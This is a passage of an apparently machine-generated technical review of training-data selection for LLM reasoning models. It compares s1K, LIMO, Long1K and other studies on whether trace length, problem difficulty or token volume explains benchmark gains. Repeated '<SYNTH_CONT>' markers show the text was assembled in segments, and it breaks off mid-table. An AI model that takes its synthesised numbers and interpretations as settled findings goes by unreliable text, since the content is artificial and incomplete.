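Their own test of length control avoids this by giving every version 256 updates. H-MSAE picks 50,000 examples from a pool of 939,000 and limits how many can come from each length range. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, removing those limits lowered the average score from 46.79 to 45.70, and removing the quality scores lowered it to 45.35. Removing both lowered it to 45.07. In this experiment, controlling the mix of lengths raised the average score by about one point, slightly less than controlling quality did.

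## What did s1 and LIMO find about long reasoning traces?

Reasoning benchmarks have answer keys, so a judge's preference for long answers no longer affects the scores. The main complication is difficulty, because hard problems tend to need long solutions. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked the 1,000 examples in s1K, they treated the length of a trace as a sign of how hard its question was, and they favoured long traces in the final draw.

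### From 59,029 questions to 1,000

The pool drew on 16 sources. More than half of the questions (30,660) were mathematics problems from the NuminaMath collection. The others included olympiad questions in several sciences, problems from standardised tests such as the SAT and LSAT, and 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral exams in probability. After Gemini wrote the traces, Muennighoff and colleagues filtered the pool in stages.

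| Stage | What happened | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Removed questions where the request to Gemini had failed | 54,116 |
| Quality | Removed badly formatted ones, such as those referring to missing images | 51,581 |
| Difficulty | Removed those that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could solve | 24,496 |
| Diversity | Sampled across 50 subject domains, favouring long traces | 1,000 |

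In the difficulty stage, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the two models' answers against reference solutions. Muennighoff and colleagues later trained one of the two models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so the remaining questions were ones it had failed before training.

The team exempted 384 questions from the later filters because it already trusted their sources. Problems from MATH still had to meet a length requirement, qualifying only if Gemini had solved them with a trace of more than 5,600 tokens.

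For the remaining 616 places, Claude first assigned each question to a domain, such as geometry or quantum theory. Muennighoff and colleagues then repeatedly chose a domain at random, ranked its questions by trace length, and drew one using these weights:

weight = 2^(−rank), where rank 1 is the longest trace

The longest trace in a domain therefore has about a 50% chance of being drawn. The chance is about 88% for the three longest combined and about 0.1% for all those below tenth place combined. The 50 domains supplied about 12 questions each on average, and in a large domain those would be close to the 12 longest traces. Examples in s1K are still only about 30% longer than the average trace in the pool, probably because small domains run out of long traces.

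### Length alone against the full selection

Muennighoff and colleagues tested which criteria mattered by training the same model on four alternatives to s1K: 1,000 random examples, 1,000 spread evenly over the domains, the 1,000 with the longest traces, and the whole pool. The brackets show a 95% confidence interval for each set's difference from s1K, in percentage points.

| Training set | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
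|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| 1K-longest | 33.3 (−36.7 to 0.0) | 90.4 (−5.0 to −0.2) | 59.6 (−5.1 to 10.1) |
| 1K-random | 36.7 (−26.7 to −3.3) | 90.6 (−4.8 to 0.0) | 52.0 (−12.6 to 2.5) |
| 1K-diverse | 26.7 (−40.0 to −10.0) | 91.2 (−4.0 to 0.2) | 54.6 (−10.1 to 5.1) |
| 59K-full | 53.3 (−13.3 to 20.0) | 92.8 (−2.6 to 2.2) | 58.1 (−6.6 to 8.6) |
| No further training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |

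1K-longest contains the 1,000 longest traces in the pool, so no other set of 1,000 examples from it has more trace text. The model trained on it solved five fewer problems than the s1K model on AIME24 and 13 fewer on MATH500. It also solved one fewer than the random-sample model on each test. If length or token volume determined performance in mathematics, 1K-longest should have been the best of the small sets. A difference of one problem means nothing by itself, but these results don't show the large advantage that the longest responses had over random ones in some of the instruction-tuning experiments.

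The results differed on GPQA Diamond, where the model trained on the longest traces answered 118 of the 198 questions correctly, compared with 114 for s1K and 103 for the random sample. Its lead over s1K is well within the noise. Muennighoff and colleagues don't give an interval for its 7.6-point lead over the random sample, but their other GPQA intervals extend about 7.5 points either side of the difference, so a similar interval would put this lead on the edge of significance. On science questions, picking by length alone did as well as the full selection procedure. Muennighoff and colleagues don't explain why. The longest traces could come disproportionately from science questions, but that is a guess.

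The 1K-diverse result is the strangest in the table. Training on a thousand reasoning traces from the same teacher raised the MATH500 score by seven points but left the AIME24 score unchanged, so imitating some long-form reasoning evidently isn't enough for the hardest problems.

### How firm are the differences?

Muennighoff and colleagues write that random, diverse and longest selection all did significantly worse than s1K, by an average of around 30% on AIME24. The average gap is 17.8 percentage points, so the 30% must be a relative decline, although the figures in the table put that decline at about 36%.

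s1 computed the intervals with a paired bootstrap. For AIME24, this means drawing 30 problems at random from the test's 30, with repeats allowed, and recording the difference between the two models' scores on them. The interval is the middle 95% of the differences from 10,000 such draws. The paper counts a set as confidently worse than s1K only if the whole interval lies below zero.

The AIME24 interval for 1K-longest ends at exactly 0.0, so it doesn't exclude zero. An interval of about that shape would arise if only the s1K model solved seven of the problems, only the 1K-longest model solved two, and both models got the same result on the other 21. If each of those nine problems were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur about 18% of the time. The difference between s1K's 50% and 1K-longest's 33% is five problems, which is weak evidence that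 the longest traces are worse.

The evidence against 1K-longest is slightly stronger on MATH500, where the interval ends just below zero, at −0.2. The random and diverse sets show clear losses on AIME24, but their intervals on MATH500 reach zero. None of the small sets is confidently worse on GPQA Diamond. The claim that all three selections are significantly worse therefore depends on MATH500 for the longest set and on AIME24 for the other two.

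Even these intervals are too narrow, because the bootstrap accounts only for chance in which problems are on the test and treats the two trained models and their answers as fixed. Muennighoff and colleagues trained once on each set, so the intervals leave out how much the score would change if they trained again with the examples in a different order. The intervals also leave out the choice of examples in 1K-random, which is a single draw from a large pool. A model trained on another random thousand might have solved several more or fewer problems.

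Generating the answers also adds variation. Muennighoff and colleagues found that scores could change noticeably between evaluations of the same model with the same settings, even when it always picked its most probable token. Changing how many questions the software processes at once slightly alters the arithmetic. In a trace of thousands of tokens, that small difference can lead the model to pick a different token at one point, which changes the rest of the solution.

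### What the longest set leaves untested

The comparison tests whether length alone is enough, but not whether the other criteria would work without it, because s1K itself is heavily weighted towards long traces. Training on hard, varied questions with short traces would have tested this, but Muennighoff and colleagues didn't do that.

The closest test of trace length is the comparison between 1K-diverse and s1K. Both spread their examples across domains, but s1K also drops the questions that the Qwen models could solve and favours long traces. The model trained on s1K solved seven more problems on AIME24, and the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero by a wide margin. Because s1K combines these changes and also includes 384 hand-picked questions, the gain could come from difficulty, length or trusted sources.

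Length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. A model may write a long trace because the problem needs many steps, or because it made a mistake and kept trying to recover. Muennighoff and colleagues saw signs of the second cause when they resampled their trained model's answers to AIME24 problems until every answer fitted under a token limit. Accuracy fell as they raised the limit from 3,500 to 16,000 tokens. Their explanation is that short answers tended to be those where the model had the right approach from the start, while long ones contained more mistakes and backtracking.

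If Gemini's traces follow the same pattern, picking the 1,000 longest would select the problems it had the most difficulty solving. Those traces may be poor solutions to copy, and their questions are not necessarily the most useful ones. The model also trained on many incorrect solutions, since only 53.6% of the traces in s1K reach a correct answer.

The 59K-full row is the paper's main evidence that a small set is enough. The full pool has 59 times as many examples as s1K and about 45 times as many tokens, and training on it took 394 GPU hours, compared with seven for s1K. The resulting model did not perform detectably differently from the one trained on s1K. It solved one more problem on AIME24, one fewer on MATH500 and one more on GPQA Diamond.

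The AIME24 interval is still consistent with the full pool being up to six problems better or up to four worse. The comparison is also between a filtered set and an unfiltered one. By the paper's description, the full pool includes about 7,400 questions that the quality stage removed, as well as the easy ones that the difficulty filter removed. A fairer test of quantity would have used all 24,496 questions that passed the difficulty filter.

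### The same questions with a different teacher

Muennighoff and colleagues later created s1K-1.1 by replacing Gemini's traces for the same 1,000 questions with traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. R1's traces tend to be longer, although the paper doesn't give their average length. The scores below are for the 32-billion-parameter model with budget forcing, which makes the model continue reasoning when it would otherwise stop.

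| Benchmark | s1K | s1K-1.1 | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 0 |
| MATH500 | 93.0 | 95.4 | +12 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.6 | 63.6 | +8 |

Because the questions are identical, their difficulty and subject matter can't explain the gains. This makes the teacher comparison a better experiment than 1K-longest against 1K-random, where the questions changed along with trace length. But replacing Gemini with R1 changed more than length. R1 is the stronger model, scoring 79.8% on AIME24 against Gemini's 60.0%. Its traces are also correct more often, at 63.0%, which gives the student about 94 more correct solutions to learn from. The wording of the traces and the way they check steps differ too. Any of these differences could have produced the improvement, with or without the extra length.

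The AIME24 score didn't change, though longer traces and a stronger teacher might have been expected to help most there. The student trained on Gemini's traces was already within one problem of Gemini, while the one trained on R1's traces scored 23 points below R1, so it hadn't learned everything its teacher could do. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so a modest gain could also have gone unnoticed.

If the intervals from the earlier comparisons are a guide, the 2.4-point increase on MATH500 is at the edge of significance and the 4-point increase on GPQA Diamond is within the margin of error. Separating the effect of trace length from the effect of the teacher would require having R1 solve each question several times, then training one student on its short correct traces and another on its long correct ones.

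### LIMO's two versions and its quality score

LIMO exists in two versions, and their figures don't always match. The original set from February 2025 has 817 examples. In July 2025, Ye and colleagues released a new set of 800 with a revised paper. Both versions use the same base model.

| | Original LIMO | Revised LIMO |
|---|---|---|
| Example count | 817 | 800 |
| AIME24 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| MATH500 | 94.8 | 95.6 |
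| GPQA | 66.7 | 70.7 |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 72.8 | 78.1 |

The six-point rise on AIME24 came with slightly fewer examples, so it must come from better selection, training or chance. The revised paper also changed the evaluation, averaging four answers to each AIME24 problem instead of 16. The original model scored 44.6% on the 2025 contest.

For the revised set, Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of mathematics problems and discarded any that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved within four attempts. They then had a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, try each remaining problem 32 times, and kept the 2,125 that it solved only one to three times. This measures difficulty much more directly than trace length does, and it excludes problems that the stronger model never solved.

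Length enters at the next step. Ye and colleagues collected several solutions to each problem from DeepSeek-R1, its distilled version and the reasoning model QwQ-32B. They scored every solution by a fixed rule:

score = 0.30 × length + 0.20 × checking words + 0.25 × tentative words + 0.25 × connectives

Checking words include "check" and "verify", tentative words include "perhaps" and "might", and connectives include "therefore" and "since". The rule counts how often these words occur relative to the length of the text, so a solution can't raise those three parts of its score merely by being longer. LIMO kept the highest-scoring solution to each problem, ranked the resulting 2,125 solutions, and took the top 800. Like s1K, LIMO is therefore weighted towards long traces, but its selection favours them among solutions to the same problem as well as between problems.

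### Do the five quality levels separate quality from length?

LIMO tested how much solution quality matters, using 500 problems that each had several solutions. It sorted the solutions into five levels, from L1 (worst) to L5 (best), and trained a separate model on each level. Performance rose with every level on both AIME24 and MATH500. LIMO reports that the L5 model scored about 15 points higher than the L1 model on AIME24 and about 12 points higher on MATH500.

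This design controls for more than the s1 ablations do. Every level uses the same set of problems, and in the revised version all the solutions are correct, so the differences between the models can't come from harder questions or a larger share of wrong answers.

They could easily come from length, though. In the revised paper, length makes up 30% of the score that defines the levels. If two solutions use checking words, tentative words and connectives at the same rate, the longer one scores higher even if the extra text is padding. The other 70% counts words that are common in exploratory traces and rare in concise proofs. No part of the score measures whether the reasoning is clear, relevant or efficient, so higher "quality" mostly means that a solution reads more like a long reasoning trace.

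The original version classified solutions more loosely, by organisation, explanation and self-checking, without the formula. But its L1 solutions mostly listed the basic steps with little elaboration, while its L5 solutions explained and verified them, so the levels almost certainly differed in length there too. Ye and colleagues don't report the average solution length at each level, but they do report that models trained on higher levels generally wrote longer answers.

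The original comparison also mixed solutions by human experts and AI models. Human solutions to competition problems are usually brief, so part of the gap between levels may come from who wrote the solutions. A reasoning model's text might be easier for a student model to imitate for reasons unrelated to length or quality.

Despite these problems, LIMO adds evidence that 1K-longest couldn't, because it varied the solutions while keeping the questions fixed. More elaborate solutions helped LIMO, whereas choosing the questions with the longest traces didn't help s1 in mathematics. The two results are compatible if elaboration is useful on a given problem but trace length is a poor guide to which problems to include. A set of solutions sorted by length within each quality level would test this directly.

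### Harder questions and larger sets

Another LIMO experiment kept the teacher and the number of examples fixed and changed the problems. Ye and colleagues chose 500 easy problems from levels 1 and 2 of MATH, 500 harder ones from levels 3 to 5, and 500 from past AIME contests. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions. Training on the AIME problems gave a score of 51.5% on AIME24, which Ye and colleagues describe as a 16% improvement from changing the problems alone.

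Some of the improvement on AIME may come from familiarity with the format, since the model trained on past AIME problems. Familiarity can't explain all of the results, because the same model also did best on MATH500, at 91.2%, without training on any MATH problems. Trace length could also explain the results. Ye and colleagues confirmed the difficulty ordering of the three sets by showing that various models solved fewer problems and wrote longer solutions on the harder sets. The harder sets therefore probably had longer R1 traces and more training tokens, even though each set had 500 examples.

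To test the effect of set size, Ye and colleagues trained on larger and larger portions of the ranked pool. They used 15 epochs and batches of 64 examples for every size, and the last column lists the approximate number of updates that result.

| Examples | AIME24 | MATH500 | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 16.5 | 79.4 | 0 |
| 400 | 57.5 | 94.8 | 94 |
| 800 | 63.3 | 95.6 | 188 |
| 1,200 | 64.2 | 95.4 | 281 |
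| 2,000 | 69.6 | 95.8 | 469 |

The first 400 examples account for most of the improvement. Training on them also gives almost exactly the same scores as the original 817-example LIMO. Ye and colleagues conclude that returns diminish beyond 800 examples and describe an early plateau.

MATH500 scores level off, but with 95% of the problems solved they have little room to rise. The AIME24 scores look less like a plateau. Doubling the set from 400 to 800 examples adds 5.8 points, and going from 800 to 2,000 adds another 6.3, or nearly 5 points per doubling. Each doubling therefore adds about the same amount, even though each additional example adds less. This pattern is only suggestive because AIME24 has just 30 problems, but LIMO's best model was the one trained on the most data.

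Ye and colleagues added examples in rank order, so the later ones also had lower quality scores. If the score reliably predicted usefulness, these examples should have contributed less than random additions would. The number of examples, the token volume and the number of updates all grew together, so the experiment can't show which of them produced the gain.

### More text and a different base model

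Two much larger datasets provide a rough check on token volume. LIMO trained the same base model separately on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath and on OpenThoughts-114k, whose solutions came from DeepSeek-R1. The NuminaMath model scored 6.5% on AIME24, ten points below the base model, while the OpenThoughts model scored 50.2%.

The original LIMO set contains at most about 13.4 million response tokens, and 100,000 examples exceed that if they average more than 134 tokens each. Both large sets therefore almost certainly contain more text, yet LIMO beat them, so total tokens alone can't explain its success. The NuminaMath result suggests that training on many ordinary step-by-step solutions can even lower performance, though Ye and colleagues attribute the drop to poorly curated reasoning and don't test length separately.

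The OpenThoughts comparison deserves more caution because LIMO's lead may partly reflect a weak baseline. The OpenThoughts model was trained on 114,000 traces distilled from R1, yet it scored only 80.6% on MATH500, barely above the base model's 79.4%. In s1's results table, Bespoke-32B reached 93.0% after training on 17,000 examples from the same teacher. It is hard to see why the larger set would do so much worse unless the data mix or the training run was a poor fit.

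Changing the base model had nearly as large an effect as replacing the NuminaMath examples with LIMO's. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same size and architecture as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on the revised LIMO set. It scored 9.2% on AIME24 and 65.2% on MATH500, while the newer model scored 63.3% and 95.6%. Within the Qwen2.5 family, AIME24 scores ranged from 2.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 68.3% for the 72-billion-parameter model. All of these models trained on the same long traces, so a model needs considerable ability beforehand to benefit from them.

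## Does the length of the traces matter more than the difficulty of the problems?

Hard problems usually need long solutions, so the s1 and LIMO results can't show whether a model learns from the difficulty of a problem or from the amount of reasoning written about it. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models*, tried to separate the two by building easy problems with long solutions. (The first author is not the Shen who studied long instruction responses in 2024.) They had a practical motive, since only 7.3% of LIMO's traces run past 15,000 tokens and traces that long normally come from rare, very hard problems. If length alone is what matters, developers can make as many long traces as they want from ordinary problems.

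### Easy problems made long

Shen and colleagues ran two comparisons on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In each, the easy and hard sets had the same number of examples and similar trace lengths, so their token volumes were about equal.

For the first comparison, a language model extracted short descriptions of mathematical concepts from existing problems and combined them four at a time into new problems. The easy version asked several simpler questions, while the hard version asked a single question that drew on all four concepts. Training on either set gave nearly the same scores. On AIME24, the 7B model reached 13.3% with the easy set and 10.0% with the hard one.

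The second comparison used prompts that each joined two unrelated easy problems. One prompt combines a problem about how long 48 blacksmiths need to shoe 60 horses with one about how many hot dogs are left over after packing them in fours. Its hard counterpart is a single problem about the angle at which a falling ladder starts to slip. The 32B model scored 33.3% on AIME24 after training on either set, and the 7B model did better with the joined problems.

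Shen and colleagues conclude that length matters more than difficulty, but the AIME24 scores only weakly support this. The 7B gap is one problem out of 30. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), a large study of reasoning data, lists 15.0% for what appears to be the same model before any further training, so the model may have learned nothing useful for AIME from either set. At 32B, both scores are 33.3%, each with a standard error of almost 9 points. Training on hard problems could therefore help a model solve several more AIME problems without a detectable difference in the scores. The MATH500 scores, which were also close, are better evidence.

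The first comparison is also weak because the two sets may not have differed much in difficulty. The prompt for writing the easy problems also calls for hidden constraints, a solution path that isn't obvious and a point where the solver has to stop and think. It even rules out problems that are difficult only because they have more steps, although the experiment needed something close to that. Shen and colleagues don't report how often any model could solve either kind. The second comparison is less open to this objection, since the horses and hot dogs are plainly easier than the ladder.

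### What joining two problems tests

Joining two problems doubles the tokens in an example without making either chain of reasoning deeper, since nothing in the hot-dog solution depends on the blacksmiths. If the joined problems are as useful as one hard problem, then two short chains can replace one long chain of the same total length. That would support the case for token volume and weaken the idea that models need to see long chains of reasoning.

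The experiment lacks a control in which the same easy problems stay separate, as twice as many examples. Suppose the hard set has 1,000 traces of 8,000 tokens each:

| Set | Example count | Tokens per example | Token volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, single | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8 million |
| Easy, joined | 1,000 | 8,000 (two solutions of 4,000) | 8 million |
| Easy, separate (not tested) | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8 million |

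If the separate problems worked as well as the joined ones, the total amount of text would be enough to explain the result. If they worked less well, long responses would have some benefit of their own, perhaps because the model practices writing for longer before it stops. Both training runs would also need the same number of updates.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared compound traces with isolated pieces in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, and found that models generalised better from the compound traces. In these traces, later steps select and reuse the results of earlier ones. The comparison therefore suggests that connected reasoning has some value beyond its parts, but it doesn't show whether joining unrelated problems helps.

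### The ladder from 1,500 to 12,000 tokens

In a separate experiment, Shen and colleagues sorted problems of similar difficulty by trace length and trained the 32B model on 300 examples at each of four lengths: 1,500, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 tokens. MATH500 accuracy rose from 87.6% to nearly 93%, and GPQA Diamond accuracy from 56.9% to over 63%. Each doubling of length added roughly 2 points on each test, a pattern the paper calls a scaling law.

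The MATH500 gain is about 27 problems, too many to be luck. The GPQA gain is about 12 questions. Taken alone, it might be luck, because the confidence intervals in the s1 ablations extended about 7.5 points either side of a GPQA difference.

Because every set has 300 examples, token volume rises with trace length, from 0.45 million to 3.6 million. The results therefore can't show whether any benefit comes from longer traces or from more text. Shen and colleagues didn't train on a set of 2,400 examples at 1,500 tokens each, which would have had the same volume as the set with the longest traces.

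It is also doubtful that difficulty stayed constant. Shen and colleagues don't explain how they measured it. When a teacher needs 12,000 tokens for one problem and 1,500 for another with the same difficulty label, the label probably doesn't fully capture difficulty. The sets with the longest traces may also contain harder problems.

Muennighoff and colleagues measured the same base model at 49.0% on GPQA Diamond before further training. If the two evaluations are comparable, training on the first 0.45 million tokens added about 8 points, more than the next eightfold increase in length and volume together.

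### Long1K

Shen and colleagues then built a full training set, Long1K, by joining problems. Of its 1,000 examples, 800 each contain two randomly chosen mathematics problems from OpenThoughts-114k with DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and a few connecting sentences mark the move from the first problem to the second. The other 200 are single problems from s1K-1.1, which they added so that the model wouldn't overfit to the joined format.

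The joined examples are about 32,000 tokens each, or about 25.6 million tokens in total, which is more than five times the volume of s1K and nearly twice the upper estimate for LIMO. The three sets are similar only in number of examples, though the paper describes them as being of "comparable size".

| Model | Example count | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long1K-32B | 1,000 | 95.6 | 50.7 | 53.3 | 71.1 |
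| s1.1-32B | 1,000 | 89.0 | 64.7 | 49.3 | 60.1 |
| LIMO | 817 | 94.8 | 57.1 | 49.3 | 66.7 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 114,000 | 90.6 | 66.0 | 53.3 | 61.6 |

Long1K-32B has the best scores on MATH500 and GPQA Diamond, but on AIME24 it is 14 points behind s1.1-32B, or about four problems. OpenThinker-32B was trained on the larger pool that supplied most of Long1K. Long1K-32B did better than OpenThinker-32B on two of the tests, tied on AIME25 and did much worse on AIME24. Some of the gaps depend on the evaluation procedure. Muennighoff and colleagues measured s1.1-32B at 95.4% on MATH500 with budget forcing, which would leave Long1K-32B almost no lead.

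Long1K isn't a test of easy problems either. Two solutions have to average about 16,000 tokens each to fill a 32,000-token example, and Shen and colleagues say that traces that long are scarce and usually come from very hard problems. Even if the selection was random in subject, the length target would have strongly favoured hard problems.

### A theory in which difficulty matters without long traces

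Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, study a much simpler model where difficulty has an exact definition. A transformer with one attention layer receives pairs of inputs and outputs, where each output is a weighted sum of the input's features, and must estimate the weights. At test time it can refine its estimate over several steps, which serve as a chain of thought.

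The covariance matrix of the input features defines a task. Its eigenvectors are the directions in which the inputs vary, and its eigenvalues measure how much they vary in each. Javanmard and colleagues interpret the directions as skills and the eigenvalues as how strongly the task exercises them. Then:

hardness = sum of the eigenvalues ÷ smallest eigenvalue

A task is hard if it needs some skill that its examples exercise only faintly. After k steps of refinement, the expected squared error is at most about

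d × (1 + n ÷ (1 + hardness))^(−2k)

where d is the number of features and n is the number of pairs in each training prompt. With n = 20, cutting this bound to a hundredth of its starting value takes 3 steps for a task of hardness 10 and 13 steps for a task of hardness 100. Harder tasks need longer chains, as reasoning models' behaviour would suggest.

Javanmard and colleagues also derive which tasks to train on. If the target task is hard and the training mixture matches it closely in its weakest direction, at least half of the mixture must be hard tasks. A mixture of mostly easy tasks would exercise every skill too strongly to resemble a target that exercises one skill only weakly.

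Training in this theory uses no chains of thought, so the benefit of hard tasks can't come from longer traces. Difficulty can therefore matter independently of length, at least in principle. But hard tasks help here because they resemble a hard target, and the proof covers linear regression rather than language.

The experiments do little to extend the difficulty result. In a simulation with four kinds of task, the selection formula gave more weight to the hard and varied ones, which mainly confirms that the formula behaves as the theory predicts. A test that trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning varied the subject of the problems. Training on greatest-common-divisor problems raised accuracy on such problems from 27.2% to 38.4% among the longer answers, while training on polynomial roots lowered it to 20.8%. This supports training on relevant problems but doesn't test whether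 they should be hard.

### Length and difficulty as selection rules

Developers choosing from a large pool can rank examples by length or by difficulty, and two studies compare these rules directly. In *Select2Reason*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on 10% of a pool of 196,000 mathematics problems with correct R1 traces. They ranked difficulty using a judge model trained to predict which problems the base model would fail. A combined rule weights difficulty at 25% and length at 75%. AMC23 and OlympiadBench are two further tests of competition mathematics.

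| Training data | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 33.1 | 26.7 | 75.3 | 51.0 |
| Hardest 10% | 41.0 | 31.2 | 78.7 | 53.0 |
| Longest 10% | 42.5 | 31.2 | 80.5 | 53.5 |
| Combined 10% | 43.3 | 33.5 | 80.8 | 54.8 |
| Full pool | 46.5 | 35.2 | 81.6 | 56.0 |

Both rules clearly beat random selection, and the difference between them is small. The longest tenth contains more trace text than any other tenth of the pool, so training on the hardest problems worked almost as well with fewer tokens. On a second pool, which includes many questions that need no reasoning, selecting the hardest problems gave better results on AIME25 (19.4% to 17.3%), while selecting the longest traces gave better results on AMC23 (65.6% to 62.7%).

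Yang and colleagues also found that the longest traces were much better than the shortest, which hardly helped. But their example of a short trace adds 6 and 4 and then 30, and some of the other short traces are empty. This comparison in *Select2Reason* is therefore as much between hard and trivial problems as between long and short traces. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) similarly reports that 4,000 long traces beat 4,000 short ones, although the long ones contained more redundant steps than those the paper's own method selected.

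In a larger comparison, Guha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples for each selection rule, with R1 as the teacher. For the length rule, GPT-4.1-mini answered each question and they kept the questions with the longest answers. For the difficulty rule, GPT-4o-mini rated each question on a ten-point olympiad scale. The scores below are averages over tests in the same field as the questions.

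| Questions | Longest answers | Rated hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.0 | 59.3 | 56.6 |
| Science | 50.9 | 46.4 | 44.6 |
| Code | 26.8 | 27.7 | 28.6 |

In mathematics and science, selecting questions by answer length works far better than selecting them by difficulty. For code, neither rule beats a random choice on the code tests, although the hardest questions gave the best average across all three fields. The length rule also depends heavily on which model writes the answers. When GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-4.1-mini in the rule for mathematics, the score fell to 10.2%. Guha and colleagues don't explain the drop, but the longest answers may have been runaway responses to badly formed questions.

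The mathematics result is weaker support for Shen and colleagues than it first appears. GPT-4.1-mini's answers were used only to choose the questions, and R1 then wrote the traces used to train the student. A rule like this can succeed by finding good questions, whether or not long traces are useful in themselves.

To test trace length separately, Guha and colleagues had R1 answer each question 16 times, then kept either the eight longest or the eight shortest answers. In mathematics, training on the longest gave 63.9% and training on the shortest gave 63.7%, with standard errors above 1 point. A random selection gave 64.8%. The differences between longest and shortest were also small in science (48.8% against 47.5%) and code (26.9% against 26.5%). With the questions held constant, choosing longer traces made almost no difference to the scores, even though it must have increased the token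 volume.

This is the best evidence against length as the main cause, because it holds the questions constant, unlike the other comparisons. But sixteen answers to one question may not vary much in length, and the longer ones may include more wrong turns that cancel out any benefit. An eightfold range in length, like the one Shen and colleagues tested, might still have an effect.

*OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which covers questions with images, found that filtering by difficulty and removing very short examples both lowered performance, and its final recipe kept all 583,000 general examples. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) measures difficulty by how unlikely the teacher's response is under the student model, and reports that the value of unlikely responses depends on the student's capacity and how long it is trained.

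### How well trace length measures difficulty

The two rules overlap to the extent that long traces identify hard problems. Measuring that overlap requires an independent measure of difficulty, which most mathematics problems lack. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, used mazes, where difficulty can be measured by counting the operations that A*, a standard search algorithm, needs to find the shortest path. They trained a 380-million-parameter model from scratch on the algorithm's written steps for 500,000 mazes, then checked whether the model wrote more for mazes that take A* more operations.

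Trace length followed difficulty only for familiar mazes. On new mazes from the same generator, the model found a valid path 80% of the time, and its trace length roughly followed the true number of operations. On mazes from a very different generator, the relationship disappeared. The model solved only 5 of 100 empty grids, which should be the easiest of all, and on some it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. Palod and colleagues argue that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data more than how hard it is.

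This result comes from a small model trained only on mazes, so it may not apply to R1, which was trained on almost every kind of mathematics. But it suggests a risk in picking the longest traces from a mixed pool, because some may belong to questions that are unusual or badly worded rather than difficult. That would fit the GPT-4o-mini collapse.

Other evidence suggests that length is some indication of difficulty for capable models. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that wrong answers to MATH questions averaged over 6,000 tokens and right ones under 3,000, but it didn't determine whether hard questions cause long answers or long answers cause mistakes. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared traces that follow the same plan but differ in length. For one model, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25 across ordinary samples but about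 zero when the plan was fixed. The long answers were mostly attempts at harder problems, so length itself wasn't causing the errors.

How closely trace length tracks difficulty depends on which model writes the trace. On a task of matching maps to street photographs, *m2sv* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro wrote steadily longer traces as the questions got harder for people, while a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote traces of about the same length at every level.

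Some recent data selection methods don't use trace length. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to a model's weights and measures its loss on the first 100 tokens of a trace, where the teacher is usually still restating the problem. On medical questions, this loss agreed better with another model's difficulty ratings than response length did. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) uses the same idea to discard the easier problems in each source before the teacher writes any full traces.

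### A test with one problem at a time

The closest thing to a replication uses a different training method, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own responses and the teacher supplies its own next-token probabilities at every position. In *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student this way on a single mathematics problem, and repeated the experiment with 24 different problems.

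| Training problem | Average of six mathematics tests (range over eight problems) |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4 |
| One easy problem | 48.0 to 49.3 |
| One medium problem | 49.3 to 50.5 |
| One hard problem | 50.2 to 51.7 |
| Full set of about 17,000 problems | 53.7 |

Every hard problem gave a better result than every easy one. But "one example" understates the amount of text involved. If the batch size was 64, as it was for the full set, with eight responses per prompt, the student wrote over 140,000 responses in 279 updates, or up to a billion tokens.

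Hou and colleagues then cut off all the responses at the same length. Without the cut, training on one hard problem beat training on an easy one by 3.9 points on their three validation tests. With responses to both limited to 1,024 tokens, the gap was only 0.5 points. Another hard problem led a medium one by 2.4 points without the cut but trailed it by 0.9 points at a limit of 2,048 tokens. This supports Shen and colleagues, since difficulty made no clear difference once length was equal. But the first 1,000 tokens of a long solution often restate the question and try the obvious approach, so the limit may also have removed the difficult part of the hard problems from the training data.

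Hou and colleagues also trained on one hard problem with length limits of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 7,168 tokens, and accuracy rose with each increase. This is better evidence for length than the ladder of 300 examples, because the problem and its difficulty stayed the same. Token exposures also rose, by up to a factor of seven. But when Hou and colleagues extended single-problem training to 2,000 updates, accuracy levelled off after about 300, so more text of the same kind no longer helped. If that also holds at the shorter limits, the gain came from what the student practises late in a long response, and more short responses wouldn't have produced it.

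## What happens when tokens and examples are varied separately?

In most of the experiments so far, the sets with longer responses also contained more text. Token volume is the number of examples times their average length (V = N × L), so an experiment that changes one of these quantities can hold at most one of the other two fixed.

Suppose that, over some range, each doubling of example count adds *a* points to a test score and each doubling of mean length adds *b* points:

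score = c + a × log₂ N + b × log₂ L

There are then three possible designs:

| Held fixed | What changes | Effect on the score |
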